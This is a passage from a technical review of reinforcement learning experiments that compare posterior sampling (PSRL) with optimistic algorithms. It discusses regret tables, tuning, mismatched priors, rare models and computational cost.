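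*From Dirichlet to Rubin* (2022) shows that optimistic algorithms can perform well. Its algorithm, Bayes-UCBVI, uses high quantiles of a posterior in place of bonuses. On a grid of five connected rooms with 129 states, one version had about the same regret as PSRL, while UCBVI had much higher regret. The paper suggests that PSRL and its own algorithms benefit more from the low randomness of this environment. Both grids are fixed problems, so neither experiment measures Bayesian regret under PSRL's prior.

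Agrawal and colleagues tested their Q-learning method on ten random instances of each of two problems: chains of 7 to 14 states, and small grids with holes that end the episode. The version with a single draw everywhere had lower regret than an optimistic Q-learning algorithm, RLSVI and another randomised form of Q-learning. They did not compare it with PSRL. Regret was averaged over random problems, but the agent's prior, a Gaussian distribution on action values, was unrelated to how the problems were generated. They also tuned the constants of every algorithm on these two environments. For an untried action, the tuned agent draws values with a standard deviation of about 0.14 times the largest possible value. The analysed version would use a standard deviation of about 2,500 in a task where no value exceeds 1.

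The most extensive recent comparison, by Xu, Wei and Chen (2026) in *OPSRL-SSP*, covers shortest-path tasks, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal and the agent tries to keep its total cost low. They generated 20 random problems with 8 states and 2 actions and ran each algorithm 20 times on each problem. PSRL-SSP is the version of PSRL for these tasks, and OPSRL-SSP is their optimistic variant. The other algorithms are optimistic. The table shows mean regret after 5,000 episodes, with 95% confidence intervals across problems, and whether the leading term of each algorithm's regret bound is minimax-optimal.

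| Algorithm | Regret | Minimax-optimal bound |
|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP | 144 ± 59 | No |
| PSRL-SSP | 233 ± 65 | No |
| OPSRL-SSP | 252 ± 47 | Yes |
| Bernstein-SSP | 275 ± 62 | No |
| LCB-ADVANTAGE-SSP | 531 ± 176 | Yes |
| ULCVI | 940 ± 376 | Yes |
| EB-SSP | 988 ± 123 | Yes |
| SVI-SSP | 2,152 ± 163 | Yes |

UC-SSP, an early optimistic method with one of the weakest bounds in the table, has the lowest mean regret. Its interval overlaps PSRL-SSP's, so the order of the top two is uncertain. But the result contradicts any general claim that posterior sampling beats optimism in practice.

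Tuning explains some of the ranking. Xu and colleagues tuned most of the optimistic algorithms on one random problem and reused those settings on the 20 new ones. ULCVI and EB-SSP were competitive on the first problem but did poorly on the others. PSRL-SSP used its default settings throughout, which is a practical advantage. The problems are also easy to explore, because every action can lead to any state and reaches the goal about one time in nine. The generator fills each row of transition probabilities with uniform random numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. Rows made this way don't follow a Dirichlet distribution, so the agent's prior is slightly wrong here too.

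PSRL can have low regret and still be slow to become certain about the best policy. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) counts how many models an agent must draw from its posterior before one of them has a different optimal policy. Over 10,000 episodes, this number grew exponentially with a method designed to identify the best policy, but only polynomially with PSRL. Evidence also builds up slowly in the two-model example when model 2 is true, because PSRL then rarely tries left.

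### Rates, rare models and computing cost

Simulations cannot establish a rate that holds for all priors. To see the $\sqrt K$ growth that hard priors cause, an experimenter would have to choose a new prior for each $K$. The 2013, 2017 and 2022 experiments all use Dirichlet priors with independent rows, while the 2026 theorem of Goo and Hong allows any dependence between rows.

Even for one prior, a small number of runs can miss rare models with large regret. In the two-model example with a prior probability of 1/1000 on model 1, the regret of about 400 in model 1 should add about 0.4 to the average. An experiment with 20 runs has a 98% chance of never drawing model 1. If it draws model 1 once, that run typically adds about 20 to the average.

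Computing time limits what researchers can test. In a chain of 100 states, PSRL draws 20,000 random numbers and does about two million multiplications per episode, or $2\times10^{13}$ multiplications over ten million episodes. Planning accounts for most of this work. Tiapkin and colleagues reduce it with a lazy version of OPSRL that updates values only at the states the agent visits, which divides the work per episode by the number of states and keeps a regret bound of the same order.

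Sampling takes little computation in these experiments only because the priors are Dirichlet. Goo and Hong note that exact inference may be difficult for general priors, so simulation is hardest for the priors that their result covers and earlier results do not.
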